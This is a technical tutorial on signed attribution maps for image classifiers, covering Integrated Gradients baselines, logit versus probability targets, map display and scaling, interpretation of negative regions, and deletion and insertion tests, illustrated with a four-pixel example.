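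In a linear model, a pixel's contribution changes sign only when the baseline moves from one side of the pixel's value to the other. Pixel 1 is fully bright, so no baseline between black and white can make its contribution negative, and pixel 3's contribution can never become positive. Only pixels of intermediate brightness can change sign, but most pixels in a photograph are intermediate. In a deep network, changing the baseline can reverse the Integrated Gradients signs of even fully black or white pixels, because it also changes the average slope.

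Many people change the baseline without noticing. Preprocessing for image classifiers commonly subtracts the training set's average colour from each photograph and divides by the standard deviation. The division cancels out in gradient × input, but the subtraction makes 0 stand for the average colour, so the baseline becomes a uniform grey. If the average brightness in the small example is 0.4, the map becomes (1.8, −0.6, −0.8, −0.2), which adds up to 0.2, the difference between the image's score of 1 and the grey image's 0.8. With an average of 0.6, pixel 4 would get +0.2 instead of −0.2.

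Pixels that match the baseline get zero attribution, whatever colour the baseline is. This matters when the object has the same colour as the baseline. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) gives the example of skin cancer, where black is strongly associated with melanoma but a black baseline gives the lesion no importance. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), Integrated Gradients fails to highlight the black parts of a killer whale. The same article gives the example of a patient whose blood sugar is 0. With an all-zero baseline, this fatal reading contributes nothing to his predicted risk.

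Subtracting the mean moves this blind spot but doesn't remove it. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) reports that in scaled images the blind spot lies around an artificial point in the colour spectrum. A zero in the map can therefore mean either that the network doesn't use the pixel or that the pixel matches the baseline.

### Shifted inputs

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) turned this into a test. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so the values ran from −1 to 0, and built a second network with the same weights but first-layer biases that cancel the shift. The two networks compute the same outputs for corresponding images, and both are 98.3% accurate.

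The two networks had identical plain gradients, but their maps differed under gradient × input, LRP, and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline. The same thing happens in the four-pixel example, where subtracting 1 from the original four values gives (0, 0, −1, −0.5), and multiplying by the unchanged template gives (0, 0, −2, 1), the colleague's map. Integrated Gradients gave the same map for both networks when the baseline was a uniform image at the lowest value in the dataset, which is black in both codes.

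Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a reliable method must satisfy *input invariance*, meaning that a change to the input that doesn't affect the model should not affect the map. They then added a checkerboard pattern to every image, again with biases to cancel it, and Integrated Gradients failed this requirement with every baseline they tried. Only PatternAttribution, which derives its reference from the covariance of the data, gave the same map as before.

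Integrated Gradients returns the original map if you add the checkerboard to the baseline as well as to the image, because their difference and the gradients along the path are unchanged. The tested baselines failed because a uniform image no longer corresponded to the old black one. A baseline has to be specified as a picture, because a number such as "zero" identifies a picture only if the preprocessing is also given.

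The same paper also describes a shift, made from a hand-drawn cat and designed to force a chosen pattern into gradient × input without changing any prediction. In practice, someone who sees only the map and the predicted class still cannot tell that the preprocessing put the pattern there. Normalizing the data, which the paper recommends, removes a constant shift before it reaches the network, but also makes the mean the baseline.

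### What each baseline asks

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that, by completeness, changing the baseline changes the score difference that the map explains. A variable may appear "important" simply because it lies farthest from the baseline. Accordingly, Sarpong and Commey count baseline dependence as a failure only when researchers leave their baseline unstated or claim that a baseline-dependent map is canonical.

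| Baseline | Question the map answers | What gets little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | What did the light in the image do to the score? | Black pixels |
| Mean colour | What did departures from the average colour do? | Pixels of average colour |
| Blurred copy | What did the fine detail do? | Smooth areas |
| Many training images, averaged | Why does this image score differently from a typical one? | Pixels whose differences cancel |
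| Image of a rival class | Why this class and not that one? | Whatever the two images share |
| Unlearned image | Which small changes make the network lose confidence? | Pixels the search leaves alone |

Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or mean image. That seems right for photographs, where black is a colour like any other, but too sweeping for white digits on a black background, where black means that no stroke is present.

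Using a blurred copy of the image as the baseline makes the signs hard to read, though it seems a natural way to represent missing information. The difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ is then the pixel's difference from its surroundings, which is positive on the bright side of an edge and negative on the dark side. If the network's slope is the same on both sides, a single edge appears as a red line next to a blue one. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that an unlimited blur turns the image into its mean value, so a wide blur is nearly equivalent to a grey baseline. Blur Integrated Gradients, from *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020), also changes the path, accumulating gradients as the image gradually comes into focus.

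Random noise avoids favouring one colour, but some pixels will match the noise by chance. Averaging over many baselines solves this problem. *Expected gradients* uses images from the dataset as baselines, and *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) argues that this avoids forcing any particular pixel value to be unimportant. In a linear model, however, the average of wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) over all baselines is just wᵢ times the pixel's difference from the mean, so a pixel at the mean value gets zero attribution. Pixel 4, for example, gets −1 from a black baseline and +1 from a white one, which average to 0. In a deep network the cancellation need not be exact, but a small value in an averaged map may still hide large values of opposite sign.

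A baseline from another class makes the attributions show more specifically what distinguishes the input from that class. For microscope slides, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains tumour predictions relative to patches from slides without tumours. The zero vector may have an unintended meaning in that network's input space, and the dataset mean is often biased towards the more common class.

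*GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) trains an image generator, using the classifier during training, to produce a realistic image of the rival class that stays close to the original. To explain why a digit is classified as a 0 and not a 6, it generates a 6 that keeps the 0's C-shaped stroke, drops the top right corner and closes the lower loop. The part of the loop that is absent from the 0 can then get a nonzero value, which a black baseline would not allow. But the map also depends on what the generator has learned to produce as a realistic 6.

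*Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2024) uses the network to construct a separate baseline, representing absence, for each image. The method, UNI, changes the network's weights in one step that increases its loss on the image, so that the network partly unlearns the class. UNI then searches, at a fixed distance from the image, for a picture whose class probabilities under the original network match those of the image under the altered network. Ordinary Integrated Gradients uses this picture as its baseline.

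They argue that each fixed baseline brings in an assumption of its own. A black baseline missed dark parts of objects, such as a boat's hull, and a blurred baseline did badly on blurred photographs. Networks trained with blurred examples may be as confident about the blurred picture as about the sharp one. In six networks, class confidence rose much more steadily on the way to the image from UNI's baseline than from the usual baseline, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 against 0.28 to 0.88. However, UNI finds its baseline by searching for a nearby image with lower confidence, so a steady rise is close to what the search was designed to produce.

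If brightness had no limits, the change of a given length that lowers a linear score the most would move every pixel against its weight, in proportion to that weight. With the changed image as the reference point, xᵢ − x′ᵢ would have the same sign as wᵢ, and every contribution would be proportional to wᵢ². The four pixels would get values in the ratio 9 : 1 : 4 : 4, all positive. UNI matches the probabilities of all classes, so it doesn't choose its reference point in exactly this way, but it also tends to make contributions positive. A lack of negative values in a UNI map is therefore weak evidence that the image contains nothing against the class.

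Benchmarks have not shown any one baseline to be best. On 500 ImageNet photographs, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) found that ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 from a zero baseline, 0.272 from the mean and 0.304 from a blurred copy, on a measure where higher is better. For the spectral variant it proposes, the order was reversed, and the zero baseline scored highest, at 0.345. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compared twelve baselines and found that their effects on stability depended on the network. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that rankings in removal tests also vary with the baseline that replaces the removed pixels. It is therefore better to choose a baseline by the question you want to answer than by its benchmark score.

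### Logit, probability or difference

Suppose the four-pixel classifier has a second class, B, with the template (5, −3, 0, −4). B's score is 5 − 3 + 0 − 2 = 0, and the score of the original class, A, is 1. The softmax turns these scores into a probability of 0.73 for A. The last column below gives each pixel's removal effect on that probability, with black as the baseline.

| Pixel | A's logit | B's logit | A minus B | Removal effect on A's probability |
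|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | −2 | −0.22 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | 2 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0.23 |

Pixel 1 raises A's logit more than any other pixel does. But it raises B's logit even more, so blacking it out raises A's probability from 0.73 to 0.95. Pixels 2 and 4 lower A's logit but raise A's probability, because they lower B's logit more. Every nonzero sign in the map reverses if you explain A's probability, or A's logit minus B's, instead of A's logit.

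Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the general relation. With Sₖ for the logit and Pₖ for the probability of class k,

∂P_c/∂x = P_c · (∂S_c/∂x − Σₖ Pₖ · ∂Sₖ/∂x).

The gradient is positive if class c's logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average of all the logits. It is also a weighted sum of the differences between class c's logit gradient and that of each other class, with more probable classes getting more weight. A feature that raises all logits equally gets a gradient of zero.

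Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits because the probability of a class also depends on the scores of the other classes. A logit is therefore more useful for finding what supports class A by itself, while a probability is more useful for finding why the network chose A, since that choice also depends on the other classes' scores.

The gradient of a probability nearly vanishes when the network is confident, because it contains the factor P_c(1 − P_c), which is about 0.001 when P_c is 99.9%. Taking the logarithm of the probability removes only P_c, which is already close to 1, so the gradient stays small. The log-odds, log(P_c/(1 − P_c)), remove both factors. Their gradient is the gradient of the class's logit minus the average gradient of the other classes' logits, weighted by those classes' probabilities. It has the same signs as the probability's gradient but isn't shrunk by P_c(1 −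 P_c).

Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for methods affected by vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from a late layer. For Integrated Gradients and other path methods, they recommend probabilities, because the path also passes through images the network is less sure about. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found nearly the reverse, with CAM methods doing better on probabilities and integration methods on logits. The conflict may come from different aims, since this kind of benchmark gives high scores to maps that find the right region, even if their signs are wrong.

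### One function added to every logit

The strongest objection to using single logits is that the network's probabilities don't determine them. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) add the same function g(x) to the logit of every class. This multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by exp(g(x)), which cancels, so the probabilities for every image stay the same, and so does the training loss. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g.

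In the small example, let g = 4x₂. A's template becomes (3, 3, 2, −2) and B's becomes (5, 1, 0, −4). The scores rise to 5 and 4, but A's probability stays at 0.73. Pixel 2 changes from −1 to +3 in A's map and from −3 to +1 in B's. Since g can be any function, it can put nearly any pattern into a logit map. Lerma and Lucas (2023) did this to a VGG19 network in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. The network's logit heatmaps then highlighted the top left corner of the image, while its probability heatmaps stayed the same.

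Nobody adds such a function in ordinary training, but the loss doesn't rule it out. For a linear classifier, the training procedure partly constrains it. In plain gradient descent on cross-entropy loss, the updates to the class templates add up to zero, so the sum of the templates stays constant. If that sum started near zero, each logit is roughly the average of its differences from the logits of all the classes. The same is true of the last layer of a deep network. An ordinary logit may therefore already contain some comparison with other classes, although with 1,000 classes the closest competing class has a weight of only one thousandth in that average.

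Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that logit gradients look orderly, though they could be arbitrary, because each logit acts as an unnormalized log-density, a measure of how typical the image is of its class. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 with an extra loss term that brought this implicit density closer to that of the data. The gradients became more structured and, by their measures, more explanatory, while accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. Worsening the match made the gradients less structured and less explanatory. If they are right, a positive value in a logit map may only mean that the pixel makes the image more typical of that class, and the same pixel might make it more typical of another class by just as much.

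Taking the difference between two logits removes the ambiguity, because (S_A + g) − (S_B + g) = S_A − S_B for any g. In the example, pixel 2 stays at +2. This works for gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, because the map of a difference is the difference of the two maps. It fails if you take the absolute value of each map before subtracting.

To use a difference, you have to choose the rival class. Suppose a feature raises A's logit by 3, B's by 1 and C's by 5. It is evidence for A over B but for C over A, and whether it raises A's probability depends on how probable B and C are. You could use the runner-up as the rival, or weight all the rivals. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, compare two weightings for LRP. An older method, CLRP, subtracts all other classes equally,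 while theirs subtracts each in proportion to its probability. In a photograph of a spider's web, their method removed almost all of the spider from the map for "spider web". Both methods then set negative values to zero, so they use counter-evidence to remove features from the map but don't show it.

*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) also confirms that starting from the probability gives a weighted contrast, but notes that the original work evaluated its maps only by class probability. That is a fair measure for the question "why this class and not the others?", but it favours maps made from probabilities.

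Shih and colleagues object that a difference with a zero baseline isn't a real comparison. They argue that the score for "orange" stays near zero all the way from the zero image to a picture of an apple, so subtracting its map changes almost nothing. This objection is sound for differences of probabilities, but a rival's logit need not stay near zero when its probability does. In the example above, pixel 1 contributes 5 to B. Even with logits, though, a black baseline leaves out what an orange would have had where the apple picture is black, and only a baseline from the rival class can include it.

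### What to report beside the map

Sarpong and Commey's proposed ten-item checklist for attribution studies includes the scalar output, the baseline and any processing before display. Readers need a little more detail on the output and the baseline to interpret the signs.

A paper should name the class being explained and any rival class, and say whether the map explains a logit, a probability, log-odds or a difference. It should also show the baseline or describe it in terms of the original image, and state what the preprocessing does to zero. "Zero baseline" is not enough for a network that subtracts the mean. For an averaged baseline, the paper should give the source and number of samples. For a learned baseline, it should give the search settings, because the permitted distance limits how large the contributions can be.

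Researchers who present a signed map should report the output's value at the image and at the baseline, along with the map's total. Readers can then check completeness and see whether the baseline already scores highly for the class. If the researchers' argument depends on the sign of a particular region, they should also recompute the map from a second plausible baseline and report whether the sign stays the same.

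A caption for the four-pixel image could be "Contributions to the logit of A minus the logit of B, measured from a black image. The difference is 1 for this image and 0 for the black one, and the map adds up to 1." A reader who mistook this for a map of A's logit would get every nonzero sign wrong.

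## Displaying the map and reading its positive and negative regions

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and a signed map has one number for each of them. To display the map as a picture, you combine the colour channels, perhaps pool or smooth neighbouring pixels, scale and clip the results, and choose colours. A negative region can disappear at any of these steps.

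### From raw values to a picture

Suppose the red, green and blue values of one pixel contribute +0.9, −0.8 and +0.1 to the score. These add up to 0.2, the pixel's total contribution, so summing the channels preserves completeness. The pixel would look pale in a map of these sums. Its absolute values add up to 1.8, nine times as much, so it would look vivid in a map of absolute values. That map shows that the network responds strongly to the pixel's colour, but not whether the pixel raises or lowers the score.

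Setting negative values to zero before summing a pixel's contributions can inflate the pixel's value or even reverse its sign. For example, contributions of +0.8, −0.9 and −0.1 sum to −0.2, but zeroing the negative values first gives +0.8, so a pixel that counts against the class appears to support it.

One way to avoid this is to keep two totals per pixel, here 1.0 for the class and 0.8 against it. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) does this with the channels of a hidden layer, colouring a location red if its values are mostly positive, blue if they are mostly negative, and green if it has a lot of both. Another way is to keep the channels separate. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025) ranks every colour value of a photograph as its own input.

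Pooling over a region causes the same kind of cancellation. A patch containing +5 and −5 has a total of 0, and so does a patch in which nothing contributes. Smoothing can also remove small features. For example, a median filter deletes an isolated strong pixel. Some maps are coarse to begin with. BiCAM, a method for vision transformers discussed below, computes one value for each of 196 patches and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Interpolation then determines exactly where red turns into blue.

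Scaling should leave zero where it is. Dividing every value by the largest absolute value does this, and a colour scale with white at zero then shows the signs correctly. Min–max scaling, which rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, moves zero to a different place in each map. In a map that runs from −1 to 3, zero becomes 0.25. In a map that runs from −3 to 1, zero becomes 0.75 and a pixel at −0.5 becomes 0.625. Marking everything above 0.5 as "important" would then include pixels that count against the class.

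If you scale each image's map separately, a map with tiny values looks as vivid as one with large values. Hamblin and colleagues scale across images instead, so their maps of plain colour patches, which neither excite nor inhibit the feature they study, come out blank. To compare the ten maps of one digit, you also need a common scale.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) describe how they display maps from their method, CODEC. They keep only positive contributions, average them over the colour channels, apply a median filter of size 4 and scale the result to run from 0 to 1. They then multiply it by 7, clip everything above 1, and use it as a mask on the normalized photograph. Every pixel above one seventh of the maximum therefore gets the same mask strength as the strongest pixel. Where the photograph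 has its average colour, the normalized value is 0, so the mask has no effect there, however large the contribution.

Such a picture can show where the support lies, but it can't show how much there is or whether anything opposes it.

### Keeping, zeroing or folding the negative values

There are three common ways to treat negative values. For the four-pixel image, whose contributions are 3, −1, 0 and −1, they give the following results.

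| Treatment | Values | Total | What you lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the sign | 3, −1, 0, −1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Set negatives to zero | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | The difference between opposing the class and doing nothing |
| Take absolute values | 3, 1, 0, 1 | 5 | The difference between opposing and supporting the class |

Even with the signs kept, the map can mislead if you use it to rank pixels. A ranking by signed value runs from most supportive to most opposed, but many people read it as running from most to least important. Pixels 2 and 4 come last in this ranking, below pixel 3, which has no effect on the score.

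In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) trained small networks on logical tasks in which some inputs never affect the answer. For each of 14 attribution methods, they chose whichever of the treatments least often ranked an input needed for the answer below an irrelevant one.

Taking absolute values worked best for Integrated Gradients and two other gradient-based methods, deconvolution and Guided Grad-CAM. Setting negatives to zero worked best for DeepLIFT, one version of LRP, and Kernel SHAP and feature permutation, which both measure how the output changes when inputs change. The other seven methods did best with their values unchanged. Among these, the choice makes no difference for attention weights, which are never negative, or for Grad-CAM, which normally sets negatives to zero itself.

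Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT received different treatments, which is odd because their maps are usually very similar. The selection rule may explain the difference, because it favors whichever treatment scores the needed inputs above the irrelevant ones, whether or not the signs mean anything. Schwenke and Atzmueller also found that many methods gave the irrelevant inputs scores that were above zero or varied strongly. Readers therefore can't safely take a value near zero to mean that an input is irrelevant, or a small negative value to mean that it counts against the class. These were logical tasks, so the best treatment for each method might differ on photographs.

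Nyiri and Gibaru give more direct evidence that negative pixels matter. They placed MNIST digits on uneven grey backgrounds and trained a small convolutional network to 98% accuracy. For the test images it classified correctly, they kept a given percentage of the highest-ranked pixels, turned the rest black, and reran the network. With every version of LRP they tried, accuracy soon passed 95% as they kept more pixels, but then fell while about 20% to 80% of the pixels were present. They took this as a sign that the missing pixels, including those with negative contributions, also mattered.

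When they ranked the pixels by absolute value instead, their own method reached more than 98% accuracy for every digit with only 5% of the pixels. But the signed ranking did better at the smallest percentages, possibly because the strongest supporting pixels are the best ones to keep when you can keep very few. The negative pixels seemed to lie closest to the digit.

The result shows that the network uses these pixels, but not that they are evidence against the digit. If they only made the network less likely to choose the right digit, blacking them out should have helped. A pixel that lowers the logit of 9 may still help the network choose 9, as in the two-class example. Part of the dip could also be because half-blackened backgrounds are unlike anything in the training images.

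Relative LRP itself changes the size of contributions. It divides by the number of inputs at each unit instead of by their weighted sum, to avoid dividing by values near zero. As a result, a path through a strongly active unit counts for more than it does in the network's own sum. In the earlier two-input network, at (3, 1), this rule gives 0.75 and −1.75, which add up to −1, although the score is +1. Nyiri and Gibaru state that the total is conserved up to a common factor, but in this example the factor differs between the two hidden units.

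Other versions of LRP change the balance of signs on purpose. The αβ rule shares out a unit's relevance separately among the inputs that raise it and those that lower it, with weights α and β that add up to 1. One ReLU in the two-input network received +3 and −1 from its inputs and had a relevance of 4 to pass back. Depending on the rule, its inputs get:

| Rule | Input that raised the unit | Input that lowered the unit |
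|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LRP | 6 | −2 |
| α = 2, β = −1 | 8 | −4 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 4 | 0 |
| α = β = 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The total is 4 every time, so the amount of blue in an αβ map depends partly on the chosen values of α and β. With the values in the last row, which Nyiri and Gibaru include in their comparison, an input that lowers the unit's value gets the same positive relevance as one that raises it.

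### Recent methods disagree about the signs

CODEC finds groups of hidden units that act together. Melander and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to compute how much each channel of ResNet-50 contributes to the top logit across 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes its input as a combination of a few patterns, to find recurring groups of contributions.

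They regard the signs as meaningful, and in their account a positive contribution means that the output should fall if you remove the unit. In early layers, channels with strong positive contributions tended to have strong negative ones too, but this correlation was weaker in deeper layers. However, they used only the positive contributions for their groups and pictures, and left the negative ones for future work. For the pictures, they separated the signs before adding up the paths through the hidden units. A pixel with +5 along some paths and −5 along others can therefore appear as strong support, although its net effect is zero.

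That choice suits their question of what drives an output. Using such a picture to judge how strongly the evidence supports a class is riskier, particularly in early layers, where evidence for and against the class often occurs together.

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) presents BiCAM, a method for vision transformers that keeps both positive and negative values. These models split an image into patches and collect information from them in an extra slot called the classification token. For each patch, BiCAM takes the vector that the patch supplies to this token, measures how far it points in the direction that raises the class score, and multiplies the result by the attention the patch receives. It then adds these values over the last two thirds of the layers without setting any to zero.

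In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, querying "tusker" turns the elephant red and the zebra blue, and querying "zebra" reverses the colours. Su and Luo tested this more widely by comparing the positive regions with the outlines of the queried objects and the negative regions with the outlines of other objects. They measured intersection over union, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

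| Images | BiCAM, positive regions | BiCAM, negative regions | Best earlier method, positive regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2012 | 0.370 | 0.259 | 0.356 |
| COCO 2017 | 0.297 | 0.114 | 0.281 |

The negative regions overlapped other objects to some extent in VOC, but the overlap in COCO was low. On ImageNet, where Su and Luo used the whole map at once, BiCAM had the best overlap (0.542 against 0.521) but a precision of only 0.59, compared with 0.83 for the runner-up. They attribute the low precision to signed maps covering a broader area. They also used min–max scaling, which shifts the zero point, and a threshold of 0.5, so some of the extra area may come from that shift.

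They also divided the positive total by the negative total. Adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to fool the classifier, raised this ratio by 0.46 to 0.79 on average in VOC images with several objects. The change separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. But they define the change relative to the clean version of the same image, which someone trying to detect an attack wouldn't have.

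*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* compares signed and unsigned versions of one method, ERIG. Like Integrated Gradients, ERIG moves from a baseline to the image in small steps. At each step, it shares out the change in the score, Δf, among the pixels according to their squared gradients:

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ), Rᵢ = Σ wᵢ·Δf.

Here gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i, and τ controls how strongly the largest gradients dominate. Because squaring removes the gradient's sign, all pixels get a share with the same sign at each step. A pixel's total can be negative only if it gets enough weight on steps where the score falls.

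In the four-pixel example, with a black baseline and τ = 3 (the value the paper recommends), ERIG gives the pixels 0.69, 0.05, 0.13 and 0.13. These add up to the score of 1, but the counter-evidence in pixels 2 and 4 now appears as positive. Pixel 3 also gets 0.13, although it is black in both the baseline and the image.

The signed version multiplies each weight by the sign of the gradient and gives 0.69, −0.05, 0.13 and −0.13. This corrects the signs for pixels 2 and 4, but the value for pixel 3 is still 0.13. The signs also reverse wherever the score falls along the path, because Δf is negative there.

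On six networks, the signed version located objects better than the unsigned version, with an overlap of 0.18 to 0.25 compared with 0.11 to 0.16. It did worse on every measure of fidelity, stability and noise. For example, when pixels were removed in order from highest-ranked to lowest, its deletion score was 0.70 to 0.80 compared with 0.33 to 0.56, where lower is better. Small changes to the input altered the signed maps 2 to about 200 times as much as the unsigned maps.

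The proposed explanation is that gradients on the object tend to keep their sign along the path, while background gradients change sign and cancel. The unsigned map then shows where the network is sensitive, and the signed map shows where its response has a consistent direction. Removing pixels tests sensitivity, so it favours the unsigned map.

I would add a caution about the gain in overlap that comes from scaling.

 

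The pixel accuracy of the signed maps fell from 0.60–0.71 to 0.49–0.53. If min–max scaling puts neutral pixels near the middle of the range, low thresholds mark almost the whole picture as object and high thresholds mark almost none. Averaging over all thresholds would then raise the overlap and bring pixel accuracy close to 0.5, whatever the map showed. However, ordinary Integrated Gradients is also signed and doesn't have this pattern in the same evaluation, so the cause remains uncertain.

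### Real inhibition

None of these comparisons establishes that a network uses negative values to rule something out. Hamblin and colleagues looked for cases where it does. Their example is a hidden unit that detects bananas and must not respond to a duck's bill, which has a similar colour and shape.

Inhibiting a ReLU unit makes a difference only when something else in the image would otherwise switch the unit on. Once the unit is off, making its input more negative doesn't change its output. This limits what we can learn from the images that give the unit its most negative input. Those images also tend to look unrelated to what the unit detects, especially in later layers.

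Hamblin and colleagues therefore looked for *maximally tense images*, which excite and inhibit a unit at once. They multiplied each activation in an earlier layer by its gradient and added up the positive and negative products separately. An image is tense if both totals are large.

A small calculation shows why the two totals can be more informative than their difference. The function

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

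is 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1, and 0 if both are. When both are 1, the first ReLU contributes +2 and the second −2. The net result is 0, the same as for two inputs of 0, but here the negative term is doing necessary work. Without it, the function would give 2.

InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has a unit that detects curves. Some tense images had a curve in the unit's preferred orientation in one place and a curve in an opposing orientation elsewhere, so the red and blue regions were easy to interpret. In others, excitation and inhibition came from different channels at the same place. A map that sums over channels would be nearly white there.

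Large opposing totals can also arise from *superposition*, where a network represents more features than it has units and the features interfere with one another. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute values of six inputs. With twelve hidden units, enough to compute these values exactly, each input affected only its own output. With fewer units, inputs also produced positive and negative attributions for unrelated outputs, and the inhibition offset the interference.

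They suggest detecting this by checking whether the same images are tense for many unrelated units, which should not happen if the tension comes from what each unit detects. For 20 random units per layer, the images that activated each unit most were nearly all different across units. But the images with the largest attributions overlapped increasingly in deeper layers, as expected under superposition.

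This evidence comes from hidden layers, where the attributions nearly add up to the quantity they explain. In the same study, the correlation between their sum and that quantity dropped sharply at the pixel level. A blue region in a pixel map therefore needs a separate check before you call it inhibition.

### Finding out what a negative region is

A negative region can have several causes, and each of them predicts something you can observe.

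| Possible cause | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Counter-evidence | Replacing the region with several neutral fills raises the class's own logit each time |
| Support for a rival class | The region is positive in the rival's map, and replacing it lowers the rival's logit |
| Suppressor | In the data, the region has no association with the class but varies with the noise in a region that the network counts in favour |
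| Baseline | The sign changes when you use another plausible baseline |
| Biases | The map's total is far from the score, and the region changes sign between layer maps |
| Gradient noise | The sign changes between barely different copies of the image, and the average over them is close to zero |

A negative region can have several causes at once. The zebra in the elephant photograph supports a rival class, and it may also lower the "tusker" logit. You could test this by replacing the zebra with background and measuring both logits. If only the "zebra" logit changes, the region isn't itself evidence against "tusker", although it still makes that class less probable. You can't tell from the colours alone, because Su and Luo define a negative value by the effect of a tiny change, not the effect of removing the object.

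Suppressors are the hardest to recognize from the network alone. Suppose one pixel records a stroke plus haze, another records only the haze, and the network subtracts the second from the first. The second pixel has a negative contribution in every hazy image, and blacking it out raises the score, as it would for counter-evidence. Telling the two apart requires the data, which show that haze is equally common in all classes.

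The easiest checks to start with need no new data. Recomputing the map for a few slightly noisy copies of the image, and then with a second baseline, shows whether a region's sign is stable. Computing a map for the closest rival class takes one more backward pass. If the region is still negative after these checks, it is worth replacing it with more than one fill, because each fill is itself a choice of baseline.

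## Testing the map by removing features

Replacing a pixel with its baseline value should lower the class score if the pixel's value in the signed map is positive, and raise the score if it is negative. Removal tests check this across the whole map. Researchers also use them to rank attribution methods, although many published scores ignore the signs.

### Removing four pixels

You rank the pixels by their values in the map, replace them one after another with a fill colour, and record the logit after each replacement. For the four-pixel image, the map is (3, −1, 0, −1) and the logit starts at 1. The fill is black, the same as the map's baseline. Pixels 2 and 4 are tied, and the table lists pixel 2 first.

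| Ranking | Order of removal | Score after each removal |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, highest first | 1, 3, 2, 4 | −2, −2, −1, 0 |
| Signed, lowest first | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 0 |
| Absolute, highest first | 1, 2, 4, 3 | −2, −1, 0, 0 |
| Absolute, lowest first | 3, 2, 4, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |

Removing the highest value first lowers the score from 1 to −2, whereas removing the lowest first raises it to 3 before it falls. This rise tests whether the negative signs are correct. In a linear model its size is also predictable, because removing all the negative pixels should raise the score by exactly the total size of their contributions, here 2.

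Ranking pixels by absolute value does not test the signs. The reversed map (−3, 1, 0, 1) has every nonzero sign wrong, but it produces the same two curves as the correct map because its absolute values are the same. The score in the last row of the table also reaches 3, but only because pixel 1 happens to have the largest contribution and is removed last. If its weight were 0.5 instead of 3, the absolute ranking would remove it second, and the score would fall before it rose.

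The fill also has to match the map's baseline. If you turn the pixels white instead, again starting with the lowest, the score starts at 1 and then becomes 1, 0, 2 and 2. Pixel 2 is already white, so whitening it changes nothing, and whitening pixel 4 lowers the score. The map's signs are correct for a black baseline, but they fail a test with a white fill.

### Deletion, insertion and the two orders

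*Deletion* removes the highest-ranked pixels first. *Insertion* starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the two images after k steps as

I_del = I·(1 − M_k) + I₀·M_k and I_ins = I·M_k + I₀·(1 − M_k).

Here I is the original image, I₀ is the fill image, and the mask M_k is 1 for the k highest-ranked pixels and 0 elsewhere. Each score is the class probability averaged over all k. A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

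Both deletion and insertion can also start with the lowest-ranked pixels, which makes four tests. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that inserting the k highest-ranked pixels gives the same image as deleting all the others, so the four tests use only two sequences of images if they run to the end. Gevaert and colleagues stop after at most 15% of the pixels to limit the damage to the image. Deletion then produces mostly intact images and insertion mostly blank ones, so the results can differ.

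Schinagl and colleagues also use two tests called positive and negative perturbation, where "negative" refers to the order of removal, not the sign of the evidence. The positive test removes the highest-ranked regions first and the negative test removes the lowest-ranked first, while both track the share of images that the network classifies correctly. With a good map, accuracy should stay high in the negative test. This is a weak requirement for a signed map, because removing counter-evidence should raise the score. Accuracy also doesn't reflect a higher score on images that were already classified correctly.

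All these scores depend only on the order of the map's values. Adding 2 to every value in the four-pixel map gives (5, 1, 2, 1), which has no counter-evidence but produces the same curves. Testing the signs requires checking whether the curve rises and whether it stops rising where the map changes from negative to positive.

| How the test ranks pixels | What it can show about signs |
|---|---|
| By absolute value | Nothing |
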